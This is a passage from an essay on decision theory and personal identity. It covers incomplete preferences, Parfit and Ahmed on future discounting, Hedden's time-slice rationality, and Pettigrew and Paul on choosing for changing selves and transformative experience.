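No single utility function can represent the woman's preferences. She has no preference between Oslo and the full Lisbon offer, or between Oslo and the reduced Lisbon offer, so the function would have to give all three the same utility. But she prefers the full Lisbon offer to the reduced one.

A set of functions can do better. Suppose one function values her career and the other values being near her family:

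| Option | Career | Family |
|---|---|---|
| Lisbon | 10 | 6 |
| Lisbon less €100 | 9.9 | 5.9 |
| Oslo | 6 | 10 |

She considers X at least as good as Y if and only if X has at least as much expected utility as Y on every function in the set. Both functions rank Lisbon above Lisbon less €100, so she prefers Lisbon without the deduction. They rank Lisbon and Oslo in opposite orders, even after the €100 deduction, which indicates a gap in her preferences. Her preferences violate only completeness; they still satisfy transitivity and independence because each function does so separately.

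She could create a single function by giving the two considerations fixed weights. With a weight of 0.6 on career and 0.4 on family, Lisbon scores 8.4 and Oslo 7.6. If the weights are reversed, Oslo scores higher by the same margin. More generally, if an agent has finitely many options and can also choose at random between them, any choice that is undominated on a finite set of functions maximises some weighted average of those functions. An observer of one decision can therefore find weights that describe the woman as maximising expected utility. But the weights that fit today's decision may not fit tomorrow's, and she can avoid dominated options within each decision even if they don't. If her preferences over these options were complete and stable, her weights would rank the options the same way each time.

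## Does the agent have to be the same person over time?

The objection to the professor who trades his way back to contract A is that he ends up poorer and gains nothing. This objection assumes that the person who pays at the first offer is the same person who is poorer after the third. Philosophers have long disagreed about what makes someone the same person over time, and some think the answer affects how much a rational person must care about his own future.

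### Two views of personal identity

Parfit (1982), in *Personal Identity and Rationality*, distinguishes two main views of personal identity. On the Complex View, being the same person over time just consists in other facts, such as continuity of memory, character and intention, which in turn depend on continuity of the body. On the Simple View, identity is a further fact beyond these continuities, and it holds either completely or not at all.

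Both sides agree that England has lasted as a nation since Tudor times because there has been enough continuity of people, territory, culture and government. If a nation kept its territory but lost most of its people and all its laws, there might be no answer to whether it was still the same nation. Nobody would find this mysterious, because anyone who knew about the continuities would know all there was to know. On the Complex View, the same is true of people. Most of us find that hard to accept because, for example, someone about to lose consciousness who asks whether she will ever wake up expects the answer to be yes or no.

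Parfit believes the Complex View but doesn't defend it in this paper. He asks what it would imply for "Classical Prudence", which holds that doing what one knows will be worse for oneself is irrational, and that a rational person is equally concerned about every part of his future. A prudent person may give less weight to a distant year because he might be dead by then, but not because he cares less about how that year goes.

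Parfit argues that someone may rationally care less about the parts of his future to which he is less closely connected. He distinguishes connectedness, which consists of direct links such as a memory of an event or a desire that someone still has, from continuity, which can run through a chain of overlapping links. Connectedness is usually weaker over longer periods. A woman of eighty, for example, may be continuous with a girl of ten while sharing few of her memories and none of her ambitions. Parfit adds the premise that a person can rationally attach less importance to a relation when there is less of it. He rejects the simpler argument that identity must matter less if it involves less than we thought, because identity could matter less than it seemed to and still matter more than anything else.

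A defender of prudence can reply that all of a person's future is equally his. Parfit accepts this but thinks it is trivial on the Complex View. In one sense, all of a man's relatives are equally his relatives, including his cousins and, through common ancestry, the birds outside his window. It doesn't follow that he should leave as much money to the birds as to his children. Some relatives are closer than others, and a man's present self is likewise closer to some of his future selves than to others.

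Parfit says that to escape his argument, one would have to claim that it is always irrational to think a relation less important because it holds to a lesser degree. His examples, friendship and relevance, are obvious counterexamples. But a defender of prudence needs to claim only that this is irrational for a person's relation to his own future. That narrower claim needs some justification, but it is not absurd, and Parfit's examples don't refute it.

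A young man who expects to have little in common with himself at eighty might spend money that would have brought him greater benefits in old age. If Parfit is right, he is acting against his own interests, but this alone doesn't make him irrational. Parfit still thinks his behaviour is open to criticism, and suggests that the criticism may have to be moral, as it is when someone burdens other people to gain a smaller benefit for himself.

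The young man need not violate the axioms of expected-utility theory either. His utilities give his old age less weight than Classical Prudence requires, but at any one time his preferences can still be complete, transitive and consistent with the other axioms.

### Can weakening connections justify discounting?

Most people would rather have $100 now than in a year, and this is easy to justify. Money earns interest, and in a year they may be richer and need it less, or they may be dead. Ahmed (2018), in *Rationality and Future Discounting*, sets these reasons aside and considers pure time preference, which means preferring well-being sooner even when later well-being would be certain and just as good. He regards Parfit's argument as the best available defence of this preference, but argues that anyone who follows it is open to exploitation.

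Suppose Alice weights each future day by the share of her present psychology that will survive until then. Half of that psychology is memories, which fade quickly, and half is character traits, which last longer. Alice loses 50% of the memories and 20% of the traits each day. Ahmed uses these unrealistically fast rates to make the effect visible.

| Days ahead | Memories left | Traits left | Weight of that day |
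|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 80% | 0.65 |
| 2 | 25% | 64% | 0.445 |
| 3 | 12.5% | 51.2% | 0.319 |

For Alice, a unit of well-being two days ahead is worth 0.68 of a unit one day ahead, but a unit three days ahead is worth 0.72 of a unit two days ahead. She minds a day's delay less when it is further off because the short-lived connections disappear first, leaving mostly durable ones. Ahmed compares this to a lump of matter containing both polonium-212, which decays very quickly, and uranium-235, which decays very slowly. Once most of the polonium has gone, the lump decays more slowly.

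To show how someone could exploit Alice, Ahmed exaggerates the difference. Suppose a day's delay reduces a benefit to 0.2 of its value if the delay starts tomorrow, but only to 0.8 if it starts the day after. Alice is due 60 units of well-being on Wednesday and 60 on Thursday. On Monday, someone offers her 30 extra units on Thursday in return for 20 on Wednesday. The 30 units are worth 24 Wednesday units to her, so she accepts, and now expects 40 and 90. On Tuesday, she is offered 10 extra units on Wednesday in return for 40 on Thursday. Wednesday is now tomorrow, so the 40 units are worth only 8 Wednesday units to her, and she accepts again. She ends up with 50 units on each day, 10 fewer than if she had refused both offers.

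Economists call this pattern time inconsistency. Alice has learned nothing new between Monday and Tuesday, but she wants to undo what she arranged.

She would be safe if all her connections decayed at the same rate, but then Parfit's defence would work only for minds unlike ours. Giving a fixed weight to continuity as well as connectedness doesn't help, because this is like adding to the lump a third substance that never decays. She could also avoid the trap by growing more patient from day to day at exactly the right rate. Her concern would then depend on the date as well as on her connections, and Ahmed sees no reason for the date to matter.

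Ahmed concludes that discounting by connectedness is plausibly irrational. His argument is strong against letting concern change from day to day as connections change. It is weaker against Parfit's claim that a person may care less about his old age, since he could do so without recalculating the discount as he gets older. Inferring that Alice is irrational because she is exploitable also assumes that Alice on Monday and Alice on Tuesday ought to act as a team.

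### An agent who splits in two

Alice has only one future self on any given day, but philosophers also consider cases in which a person has two. Hedden's *Time-Slice Rationality* adapts an example from Parfit in which a woman called Pre steps into a teletransporter in New York. The machine scans and vaporises her body and simultaneously creates two exact duplicates, Lefty in Los Angeles and Righty in San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether Pre has become Lefty, Righty, both or neither.

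Suppose that before entering the machine, Pre must choose either $100 for Lefty and nothing for Righty, or $40 for each. Her utility for money has always been the square root of the amount, so $100 has a utility of 10 and $40 has a utility of about 6.3. She could average her two successors' utilities, or she could add their money together and take the square root of the total.

| Method | $100 and $0 | $40 each |
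|---|---|---|
| Average over successors | (10 + 0) / 2 = 5 | (6.3 + 6.3) / 2 = 6.3 |
| One purse | √100 = 10 | √80 ≈ 8.9 |

She should choose the equal payments under the first method and the unequal ones under the second. The axioms do not determine which method is right, because each option leads to a definite outcome and an agent may rank the two outcomes either way without violating completeness, transitivity, independence or continuity. Pre's square-root rule worked well while one person was spending the money, but it does not specify what to do when two people are.

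Averaging gives the same result as a gamble in which Pre has a 0.5 chance of becoming each successor. On the Simple View, she might be uncertain which of them she will be. On the Complex View, she has nothing left to be uncertain about once she knows how the machine works, so she needs another reason to average, such as equal concern for both women.

Treating the money as a single purse also assumes that the successors will share it. If Lefty gave half of the $100 to Righty, each would have $50, worth about 7.1, and the unequal payments would be better even on the averaging method. But the decision will be Lefty's, and Lefty may see no reason to part with the money, even if Pre intends them to share.

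### Time-slice rationality

Hedden uses the splitting case to argue that a requirement of rationality should not depend on whether someone is the same person as someone who existed earlier. Suppose Lefty steps out of the machine and learns something new. Hedden thinks we need to know her evidence to work out what she should now believe, but not whether she is the same person as Pre. Yet conditionalization, the standard rule for changing one's credences, requires a person's new credence in a claim to equal her old credence in it given the evidence learned. So the rule bases Lefty's new credences on Pre's old ones only if they are the same person.

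Hedden's second argument starts from a mild form of internalism, the view that being rational means thinking sensibly given one's own perspective. He takes a person's perspective to consist of her present mental state. Her past can affect what she ought to believe now only through traces it has left in her mind, such as memories. Someone who was certain at breakfast that she was eating cereal need not still be certain ten years later, when she has forgotten the meal.

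From these arguments, he derives two principles:

- Synchronicity: the attitudes a person ought to have now never depend directly on her past or future attitudes.
- Impartiality: when she works out what to think, her beliefs about her own past and future opinions count in the same way as her beliefs about other people's opinions.

Together they make up time-slice rationality, the view that, when we judge rationality, the relation between two time-slices of one person is not importantly different from the relation between time-slices of two people.

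This seems to excuse some people too easily. Hedden imagines a physicist, Fickle Frank, who switches between four interpretations of quantum mechanics in a single day without learning anything in between. Four physicists at a conference, each defending a different one, may all be perfectly rational. If time-slices are like separate people, what has Frank done wrong?

Hedden answers with Uniqueness, the principle that any body of evidence makes exactly one state of belief rational. Frank has the same evidence all day, so at most one of his four opinions can be rational. The physicists in Frankfurt can rationally disagree only because their total evidence, which includes background knowledge and memories, differs. A person who always believes what her evidence supports will have stable beliefs as long as her evidence is stable, so no separate rule of stability is needed.

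That answer is much less convincing for preferences. The paper is only about belief, but Hedden later wrote a book defending the view for all of rationality. One of the book's examples is a student who keeps changing her mind about what to study and so never finishes a degree. A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews calls her Capricious Carrie and points out that on any given day she wants a degree and has settled on a way to get one. Each of her time-slices therefore looks rational. Evidence may favour one interpretation of quantum mechanics, but it is hard to believe that rationality favours philosophy over biology for everyone. The reviewer suggests that Hedden might do better to accept that Carrie is rational and fault her for indecisiveness instead.

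### Exploited selves as prisoners

Hedden's view offers Alice a defence. In the prisoner's dilemma, each prisoner does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both betray than if neither does. Many philosophers think both prisoners can be rational and still end up with an outcome neither wanted. Hedden argues that a person who loses money by changing her credences between two sets of bets is in the same position, with her earlier and later selves as the prisoners. Calling her irrational because of the loss assumes that her selves must coordinate in a way that separate people need not, which is the point in dispute.

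Alice's trades have this structure too. The table below gives each total in Wednesday units. A Thursday unit counts as 0.8 Wednesday units on Monday and 0.2 on Tuesday.

| Trades accepted | Wednesday and Thursday | Value on Monday | Value on Tuesday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 60 and 60 | 108 | 72 |
| Monday's only | 40 and 90 | 112 | 58 |
| Tuesday's only | 70 and 20 | 86 | 74 |
| Both | 50 and 50 | 90 | 60 |

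On Monday, Alice does better by accepting the first trade, whether she refuses the second on Tuesday (112 against 108) or accepts it (90 against 86). On Tuesday, she does better by accepting the second trade, whatever she did on Monday. Yet on both days she would rather have refused both trades than accepted both. Ahmed notes that she will accept both even if she foresees this, provided the second offer comes even if she refuses the first.

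Alice obviously differs from the prisoners, who don't care about each other. Hedden replies that a person's concern for her later selves should already be part of her present preferences. He adds that his bettor loses money even though her selves share the same interests, because they disagree about how to promote those interests. He also denies that one can choose a sequence of actions at a single moment, since later time-slices must cooperate to carry it out. Isaac Levi made a similar objection to money pumps.

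The defence is less helpful to the professor with his three contracts. All his time-slices have the same cyclic preferences, so a time-slice theorist can still criticise him for having them at any one moment. The defence best suits agents like Alice, whose preferences are orderly each day but change from one day to the next. To show that Alice is irrational, a critic needs a reason why her selves should act together, beyond the loss itself.

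### Norms for thinking and planning

In *A Reply to the Synchronist*, Podgorski (2016) accepts Hedden's internalism but denies that it excludes diachronic norms. He compares Hedden's reasoning to Zeno's paradox of the arrow. At any instant, an arrow in flight occupies just one place, but it doesn't follow that the arrow never moves. Similarly, even if one's present mental state settles which beliefs one ought to have at each instant, there may be requirements on what happens over an interval, like the order "Don't move!", which nobody can violate at an instant.

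Podgorski thinks these requirements govern processes such as reasoning. He imagines a person who acquires some evidence and reasons from it to a new belief. A second person gets the same evidence and starts the same reasoning, but halfway through, a lightning strike makes her forget it. A third person is struck by lightning that happens to put her brain into the state of someone halfway through that reasoning, and she goes on to form the belief. The first half of the second person's history and the second half of the third person's together contain the same series of mental states as the successful case. But neither of these two people has formed a belief in response to her evidence, because the earlier and later states are not causally connected. We cannot detect such a connection by examining each time-slice separately.

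Such norms don't require personal identity. Lefty can finish a line of thought that Pre began, and can do it well or badly, whether or not she is the same person as Pre. Podgorski also doubts that Uniqueness explains what is wrong with Frank. If a person's evidence includes his beliefs, Frank's evidence changes whenever he changes his mind. If it includes only his present experiences, it is too limited to support much of a view about quantum mechanics.

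Podgorski makes a good case that rationality involves more than the states of separate time-slices. But Alice may not violate norms for reasoning, since she may reason faultlessly on both Monday and Tuesday from the preferences she has that day.

Michael Bratman, a philosopher of action, offers a more direct reason for stability. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), he argues that people have too little time and attention to decide everything at the moment of action, so they settle some matters in advance. A student who has decided to study philosophy can choose her courses, find a flat near the department and arrange to study with friends. Her plan is useful only if she doesn't reconsider it every morning. In later work, Bratman connects this stability with self-government, since a person who keeps abandoning her plans for no reason isn't directing her own life over time.

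A time-slice theorist can agree that planning is a useful habit and still deny that Carrie is irrational when she drops a plan she no longer likes. DiGiovanni, in *Against dynamic consistency*, worries that people mistake intentions for binding commitments and so expect benefits that only real commitments bring. If Carrie can still change her mind tomorrow, her intention doesn't bind her. But Bratman's argument doesn't require it to, because an intention that usually lasts until the next day is enough to make looking for a flat worthwhile.

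### The unity that acting requires

*Prudence and Perdurance* defends the view that people persist by having different parts at different times, as a road has different parts in different places. It locates agency in short-lived "agent-stages" rather than instantaneous slices, because deliberating and acting take time. This leaves a question that Henry Sidgwick asked in the nineteenth century: if a person is only a series of connected experiences, why should one part of the series care about another? A boy of thirteen, for example, may care nothing for the man of eighty-nine he will become. The paper answers that each stage's own desires, or those it would have under better conditions for reflection, are enough to give it a reason to promote the well-being of later stages in some respect.

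In *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency*, a 1989 reply to Parfit, Christine Korsgaard argues that a person is one agent at a given time because she needs to act as one, whether or not there is any further fact about her identity. She has conflicting desires but only one body to act with, so if half of her wants to go left and the other half right, she has to settle the conflict before she can go anywhere. Much of what people choose, such as a career or a friendship, also takes years, and to choose it, a person has to think of whoever will carry it on as herself.

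This argument is compatible with the Complex View, so it is more useful against Parfit than an appeal to the Simple View. Anomaly (2008), in *Personal Identity and Practical Reason*, argues that Kantian replies of this general kind fail. One problem is how far the unity extends. The young man who won't save may have projects that run until he is forty. Korsgaard's argument gives him a reason to identify with the man who will complete them, but not obviously a reason to care as much about the man of eighty. Lefty and Righty have two bodies, so they don't need to agree before either can move. If they should share the $100, it will be because they have some project in common.

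### Why changes of mind look irrational

Even someone persuaded by Hedden may feel that it is foolish to pay a nickel to swap a banana for an apple and another nickel to swap back. Doody (2019), in *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality, Why Does It Seem Like There Are?*, tries to explain this feeling without taking a side on whether diachronic norms exist. He compares two game shows.

In the first case, box A contains a skiing holiday and box B a beach holiday. You slightly prefer the beach, so you put a $50 voucher in box B. Then your preference changes, and you take box A without the voucher. In the second case, the prizes are a cruise and a stay on a ranch, and you prefer the ranch. A die has been rolled, and there is a five-in-six chance that the ranch is in box B, so you put the voucher there. You then learn that the ranch is in box A, so you take box A, again without the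 voucher.

You have forgone $50 in both games, but only the first choice looks irrational. According to Doody, in the first game you could have hidden your misfortune by taking box B, and the audience would have thought everything had gone to plan. In the second, the audience knows the odds and can tell that you lost a bet whichever box you take. People depend on cooperation, so they want to seem predictable and good at judging risks. Doody thinks social evolution has turned this into a lasting desire, even in private, to be able to tell a flattering and plausible story about oneself. By taking the skiing holiday, you act against a desire you have at that moment.

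If Doody is right, a time-slice theorist can criticise many changes of mind without any diachronic norm. But the criticism depends on what the agent wants, so it would not apply to someone who didn't care how her life looked as a story. She would still seem foolish to pay for the same banana twice. Doody replies that we can't fully trust our intuitions about creatures so unlike us.

### What makes one agent at a single time?

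Time-slice rationality avoids questions about identity over time, but it still requires a way to tell which attitudes belong to the same agent at a given moment. Two people can rationally disagree about whether it will rain, but a single person who believes both that it will and that it won't is irrational. Surgeons have treated severe epilepsy by cutting the main connection between the two halves of the brain. In some experiments, patients who had this surgery could pick out an object with their left hand even though they denied having seen a picture of it. We could describe such a patient as one agent with conflicting beliefs or as two agents with different evidence.

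In *Rationality and Synchronic Identity*, Hedden (2019) considers and rejects several criteria for counting agents in puzzle cases. He proposes that there are far more agents than we usually suppose. He compares this to the view in metaphysics that any things, however scattered, make up a further object, though we have no reason to notice most of these objects. On his account, which agents are worth attending to depends on our purposes in calling things rational or irrational.

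In expected-utility theory, this means that one body may support more than one preference ordering. A single ranking for the whole person is probably the right one for predicting which house the patient will buy, but a separate ranking for the half of the brain that controls the left hand may better predict what that hand will pick up.

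## How should an agent choose when its preferences will change?

A person may have one preference ordering today and know that she will have a different one by the time the results of today's choice arrive. Under expected-utility theory, she should choose using her utilities, but the theory doesn't specify whether to use her present or future ones. Before she can decide which to use, she has to work out whether her preferences will really change, because two other things look very similar to a change in preferences.

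### What counts as a change of preference?

Pettigrew imagines liking lemon sorbet best at the start of the week and dark chocolate ice cream best by Friday. On Monday, a friend offers to deliver a tub on Friday and asks which flavour to bring. He should ask for chocolate, because on Monday he already prefers chocolate for Friday. His preference is fixed but depends on the date, like a preference for green shirts at weekends.

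Suppose instead that he asks for lemon on Monday and regrets it on Friday. He may have learned on Wednesday that this shop makes a terrible sorbet. In that case his credences have changed, but he still assigns the same utilities to pleasant and unpleasant desserts.

We can detect a real change of preference by describing the outcomes fully, including their dates, and asking the agent to rank them at two different times with the same information. If the rankings differ, the preference has changed. For example, a graduate of twenty-five wants a job that will still involve constant travel when she is forty, but she knows that at forty she will want a job near home.

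The test is hard to apply to her, because she can't have the same information at both ages. By forty she will know what fifteen years of hotels are like, and it may be unclear whether she has learned something about travel or stopped caring for it.

### Explaining changes by fixed tastes

In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977), Stigler and Becker proposed that economists treat people's basic tastes as stable. People use goods, time and skill to produce what they ultimately want, such as the enjoyment of music. When someone's behaviour changes, economists should look for a change in prices, income or skill before concluding that her tastes have changed.

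Suppose an hour of listening to music gives a beginner 1 unit of enjoyment and an experienced listener 5, while an hour of cards gives anyone 3. The beginner plays cards, and years later, when she has more experience with music, she listens to music instead. She has wanted as much enjoyment as possible throughout, even though she seems to have acquired a taste for music. If she foresees that experience will make music more enjoyable, she may start listening while she still enjoys cards more, as an investment.

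Mises Daily's *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, a commentary that borrows Stigler and Becker's title, presents their proposal as startling. Someone who liked chocolate ice cream last year and vanilla this year would normally say that his tastes had changed. Stigler and Becker can agree that his taste in ice cream has changed, because their claim is about the more basic things that ice cream provides.

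Becker (1996), in *Accounting for Tastes*, later described past experience and social influence as two stocks of capital, and used them to explain addiction, habits, advertising and peer pressure. But an economist can protect the theory from any evidence by supposing that some unobserved stock has changed. Before publishing Stigler and Becker's paper, the editor of the *American Economic Review* had complained to them that the parts on addiction, habits and fads didn't seem to yield any refutable hypotheses.

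The theory becomes testable if economists specify what the stock is and how it works. For instance, a later model of addiction predicts that people will respond less to a temporary change in the price of an addictive good than to a permanent one. If this prediction is true, it supports that model, but not the general claim that every change of taste is only apparent.

Pettigrew accepts the fixed-taste explanation for ice cream, where the lasting preference is for the pleasure of eating. He finds it less convincing for Aneri, who is choosing between becoming a police officer and a conservation officer. She now values conformity slightly more than directing her own work. She expects that police work would make her value conformity much more, and that she would then find the job satisfying. She has no obvious lasting value that would explain both preferences, except perhaps getting whatever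 she prefers at the time.

If that is her fixed taste, she should add up how well each moment of her life satisfies the preferences she has at that moment. Pettigrew argues that this rule gives the wrong answer for a writer who badly wants to have written a novel but knows she will stop caring once she finishes. She would never have a finished novel while she still wanted one, yet it seems rational for her to write it. The rule would also require Aneri to join the police however much her values would change, as long as she ended up slightly more satisfied. Pettigrew thinks this gives too little weight to her present values.

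### Strotz and the approaching reward

According to Shefrin (2025), economists who speak of changing utility functions typically mean that people appear to change their minds over time. For example, someone may put a task off until tomorrow and then put it off again. The classic analysis of this problem is Strotz's *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955).

Suppose an agent values a reward at its size divided by one plus the delay in days, a simple form of hyperbolic discounting. She can have 100 on day 10 or 150 on day 12.

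| Day of evaluation | 100 on day 10 | 150 on day 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100/11 = 9.1 | 150/13 = 11.5 |
| 7 | 100/4 = 25 | 150/6 = 25 |
| 10 | 100/1 = 100 | 150/3 = 50 |

On day 0 she prefers the larger reward, and after day 7 she prefers the smaller one. She has learned nothing and the rewards have the same dates, so this is a real change of preference by the test above. She uses the same formula every day, but the formula depends on how far away each reward is, and that delay gets shorter as the days pass.

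Under exponential discounting, each day of delay multiplies a reward's value by the same factor, d. The larger reward is always worth 1.5 × d² times as much as the smaller one. If d is 0.9, this ratio is about 1.2, so on every day up to day 10 she prefers to wait. If d is 0.8, the ratio is 0.96, and she never prefers to wait. *"Eyes Open" Self Control* reports Strotz's observation that any discount function other than an exponential one leads to inconsistent preferences, though he didn't propose a particular formula. Alice, whose concern for her future fell at an uneven rate, also had inconsistent preferences.

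The harm this does depends on whether the agent anticipates it. Suppose that on day 0 she can either take 10 immediately or join a scheme that lets her choose on day 10 between the two later rewards.

- A naive agent, who doesn't foresee her change of mind, expects to wait for the 150. She values that at 11.5, so she joins. On day 10 she takes the 100, which on day 0 she valued at only 9.1.
- A sophisticated agent foresees that she would take the 100. Since 10 now is worth more to her than 9.1, she takes the 10. Strotz called this approach consistent planning, which means choosing the best plan among those one will actually carry out.
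- A precommitting agent joins the scheme and arranges on day 0 to make the 100 unavailable. She gets the 150, and would give up almost 20 of it to make the arrangement, since even 131 on day 12 is worth slightly more to her on day 0 than 10 now.

The sophisticated agent would have waited for the 150 if she could have relied on herself to do so, though someone who saw her turn down 100 in ten days for 10 today might think her very impatient. The economist Alfred Marshall earlier observed that poor people often bought coal or alcohol in small amounts, although a larger stock would have been cheaper. *"Eyes Open" Self Control* describes this as paying to restrain their own impulses.

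Precommitment is the best of these strategies according to the agent's preferences on day 0, but it deprives her of the reward she prefers on day 10. The graduate's preference at forty for staying near home may be just as considered as her present wish to travel, so she can't assume that her present self should decide, as she easily might if the later preference looked like a moment of weakness.

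### Weighing one self against another

Pettigrew's blog post *L. A. Paul on transformative experience and decision theory II* (2014) gives three cases that seem to call for weighing your present and future preferences differently. In the first, you love Disney's water parks and can pay £100 to join a twenty-year waiting list for a new one, but you know you will dislike them by then, so you should keep the £100. In the second, you expect your politics to become illiberal, and can choose now the immigration policy your country will have in twenty years. Pettigrew thinks you should choose a liberal policy, because you regard your future opinion as mistaken and not just different. In the third, you must decide now whether to leave a close friend in twenty years for your dream job. You prefer the job now, but will prefer the friendship by then. Pettigrew thinks both preferences matter, as does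 how long you will have each of them.

An agent could decide between its selves by consulting its preferences about preferences. Giang, another of Pettigrew's characters, values only seriousness but wishes he cared a little more about frivolity. That gives him a good reason to spend time with a friend whose sense of fun he might pick up. But preferences about preferences can change too. The graduate may be glad to love travel and later be just as glad to love home instead.

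Pettigrew proposes that the agent choose the option with the highest expected utility, after replacing her utility for each outcome with a weighted average of the utilities her past, present and future selves assign to it. The weights are between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. She uses only her present credences, since these should already reflect any evidence about what she believed before or will believe later. Her present utilities don't already reflect her past and future ones, because learning that she will value home later doesn't show that she is wrong to prefer travel now.

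Suppose the graduate ignores her past selves and considers one future self, who will have the same preferences whichever job she takes.

| Self | Travelling job | Home job |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 10 | 4 |
| Future | 2 | 9 |

If the present self has weight w and the future self has weight 1 − w, the travelling job scores 10w + 2(1 − w), or 2 + 8w. The home job scores 4w + 9(1 − w), or 9 − 5w. The travelling job scores higher if w is greater than 7/13, or about 0.54. With equal weights, she should take the home job, which scores 6.5 against 6 for the travelling job.

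One objection is that averaging the graduate's present and future utilities counts any concern she has for her later opinions twice, because her present utilities already include it. Pettigrew accepts that they include it if utilities just summarise preferences. On his psychological reading, however, the numbers in the table measure how strongly each self wants each job, and how much the graduate should let her future wants affect her decision is a separate question.

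Pettigrew thinks that rationality doesn't determine how much weight an agent gives to its past, present and future selves, but that some weightings are more reasonable than others. He would generally give more weight to selves who are psychologically closer to the present one, for reasons similar to Parfit's. He would also sometimes give weight to past selves whose sacrifices benefit the agent now.

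In her *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, Burri (2022) doubts that Pettigrew's theory provides much guidance. In one of his examples, Fernando can permanently commit 10% of his future pension to charity. He wants to do so now, but knows that when he retires he will prefer to spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. Giving more weight to selves closer to his present one favours charity. Burri then imagines Fernanda, who wants the portraits now but will later want to give to charity. The same weighting favours the portraits, but Burri thinks Fernanda could reasonably give her later values more weight because they are morally better. Pettigrew's theory allows either weighting, and so either choice. Burri concludes that the theory offers useful pointers, and doubts that any work in decision theory could do much better.

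### Putting two selves on one scale

An agent who has chosen her weights still needs to measure her selves' utilities on the same scale. If we double the future self's numbers to 4 for the travelling job and 18 for the home job, that self's preferences don't change, even between gambles. But the travelling job now scores 4 + 6w and the home job 18 − 14w, so the travelling job wins only if w is greater than 0.7. A graduate who gives her present self a weight of 0.6 should choose the travelling job under the original numbers but the home job under the new ones.

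The choice of zero can also matter. Adding 5 to both of the future self's numbers would raise both jobs' scores equally, because she will be the same future self in either case. Aneri's career, however, affects which future self she will have. In Pettigrew's version, her present utilities are 3 for the police and 5 for conservation. She would value police work at 10 if she became an officer, and conservation at 5 if she became a conservationist. She should join the police if her present self's weight is below 5/7. But if we subtract 6 from all the police officer's utilities, which leaves the officer's preferences unchanged, her value for police work falls to 4 and conservation scores higher whatever the weights.

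Pettigrew considers several ways to put different selves' utilities on a common scale. One is to give each self's worst outcome 0 and its best outcome 1. But then a man who kept imagining worse and worse tortures would raise the utility he assigns to a lemon ice cream, although he wants it no more than before. The economist John Harsanyi proposed another method for comparing different people, which here means imagining being each self in each situation and ranking the results. This requires the agent to empathise accurately with someone she has not yet become.

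It is hard to find two outcomes that Aneri will value the same before and after joining the police, even ones as simple as eating chocolate and vanilla ice cream, because an outcome includes everything she cares about. Eating chocolate ice cream as a police officer is one outcome, and its utility rises when she comes to value police work. She might still prefer chocolate to vanilla by the same amount as before, which would give both selves' scales the same unit, but not the same zero.

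Pettigrew answers by comparing a change in how much someone values an outcome with a gap between two outcomes on her earlier scale. Suppose the graduate at twenty-five assigns 2 to unemployment and 5 to a job with occasional travel. At forty, she might judge that her desire for the travelling job has fallen by as much as she used to prefer it to unemployment. That gap was 8, so her utility for the travelling job has fallen from 10 to 2. She might also judge that her desire for the home job has risen by as much as she used to prefer the travelling job to the one with occasional travel. That gap was 5, so her utility for the home job has risen from 4 to 9. Two such judgments fix the zero and the unit of her later scale relative to her earlier one, which rules out doubling the future self's numbers.

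This is more plausible than expecting people to know the absolute strength of their desires. People do say things like "I've gone off travelling more than I ever disliked office work." But the graduate has to choose at twenty-five, fifteen years before she will be best placed to make these comparisons. At best, she can have credences about what her future self would say.

### When the choice shapes the preferences

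At forty, the graduate will want to stay near home whatever she does now. In *Prudence for changing selves*, Bykvist (2006) considers someone whose later preference depends on her choice. If she marries, she will prefer being unmarried, and if she doesn't, she will prefer being married. She will wish she had done otherwise in either case, so she cannot follow the rule "do what you will later prefer to have done".

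| Choice | Later value of married life | Later value of single life |
|---|---|---|
| Marry | 4 | 7 |
| Stay single | 8 | 6 |

Bykvist argues that prudence depends on how you feel about a life while you are leading it, not how you would have felt about it if you had never led it. With these invented numbers, she should compare the 4 she would give married life if married with the 6 she would give single life if single, and stay single. She should ignore the 7 and the 8, which measure her feelings about a life she isn't leading. This comparison still assumes that the two possible selves use the same scale.

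Pettigrew's rule uses the same two numbers for her future selves, but also counts her present self. If she now assigns 9 to marrying and 3 to staying single, and her present and future selves get equal weight, marrying scores 6.5 and staying single scores 4.5. The two approaches disagree about how much her present wishes should count. An advantage of Bykvist's approach is that it considers how her life will go for the person living it. But if nothing else counted, she should welcome almost any change in her values that made her a little more content, which was Pettigrew's complaint about fixed tastes.

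Another of Pettigrew's characters, Deborah, has a virus that would give a child she conceived now a very high chance of developing an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, there will be no risk. She knows that if she conceives now, she will probably love that child so much that she wouldn't exchange it for any other. But if she waits, she can expect to love the other child just as much. Her expectation that she would be glad she hadn't waited is therefore a poor reason to conceive now, and the danger to the child is a strong reason to wait.

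### Experiences that can't be valued beforehand

So far, the agents have known roughly what their future selves would value. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that for some choices this is impossible. An experience is epistemically transformative if you can't know what it is like until you have had it, as with tasting durian fruit for the first time. It is personally transformative if it changes your preferences or your sense of who you are. Paul thinks having a child is often both. According to *Choosing to be changed* (McQueen, 2017), Paul is criticizing the familiar method of imagining what each option would be like and choosing the one that seems best. A person who has never been a parent can't imagine parenthood accurately enough to assign it a value.

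Paul's solution is to choose based on whether you want to discover what the experience is like and who you will become. Pettigrew objects that this replaces the original decision with a much narrower one. The novelty of parenthood is only one thing that could make it good or bad. If not knowing what parenthood is like justified ignoring the others, it would equally justify ignoring everything except parenthood's moral value.

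Pettigrew and several other philosophers reply that expected-utility theory can treat a person's own future utilities as something else to be uncertain about. Suppose that, of people who have become parents, 30% value it at −12, 60% at 3 and 10% at 10. Someone who uses these figures as his credences gets:

0.3 × (−12) + 0.6 × 3 + 0.1 × 10 = −0.8

If he assigns 0 to remaining childless, he should remain childless. If only 20% of parents valued parenthood at −12 and 70% valued it at 3, the expected value would be 0.7 and he should have a child. He needs to know only how likely he is to value parenthood to each degree, not what it is like.

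Paul worries that someone who decides this way lets statistics about other people replace his own point of view, so that the decision isn't authentically his. Pettigrew answers that the person consults the statistics as evidence about his own utilities. This is different from, say, adopting the majority's moral opinions because he lacks the courage to follow his own. The philosopher Sarah Moss objects instead that rational decisions must be based on credences that amount to knowledge, and credences based on such statistics don't.

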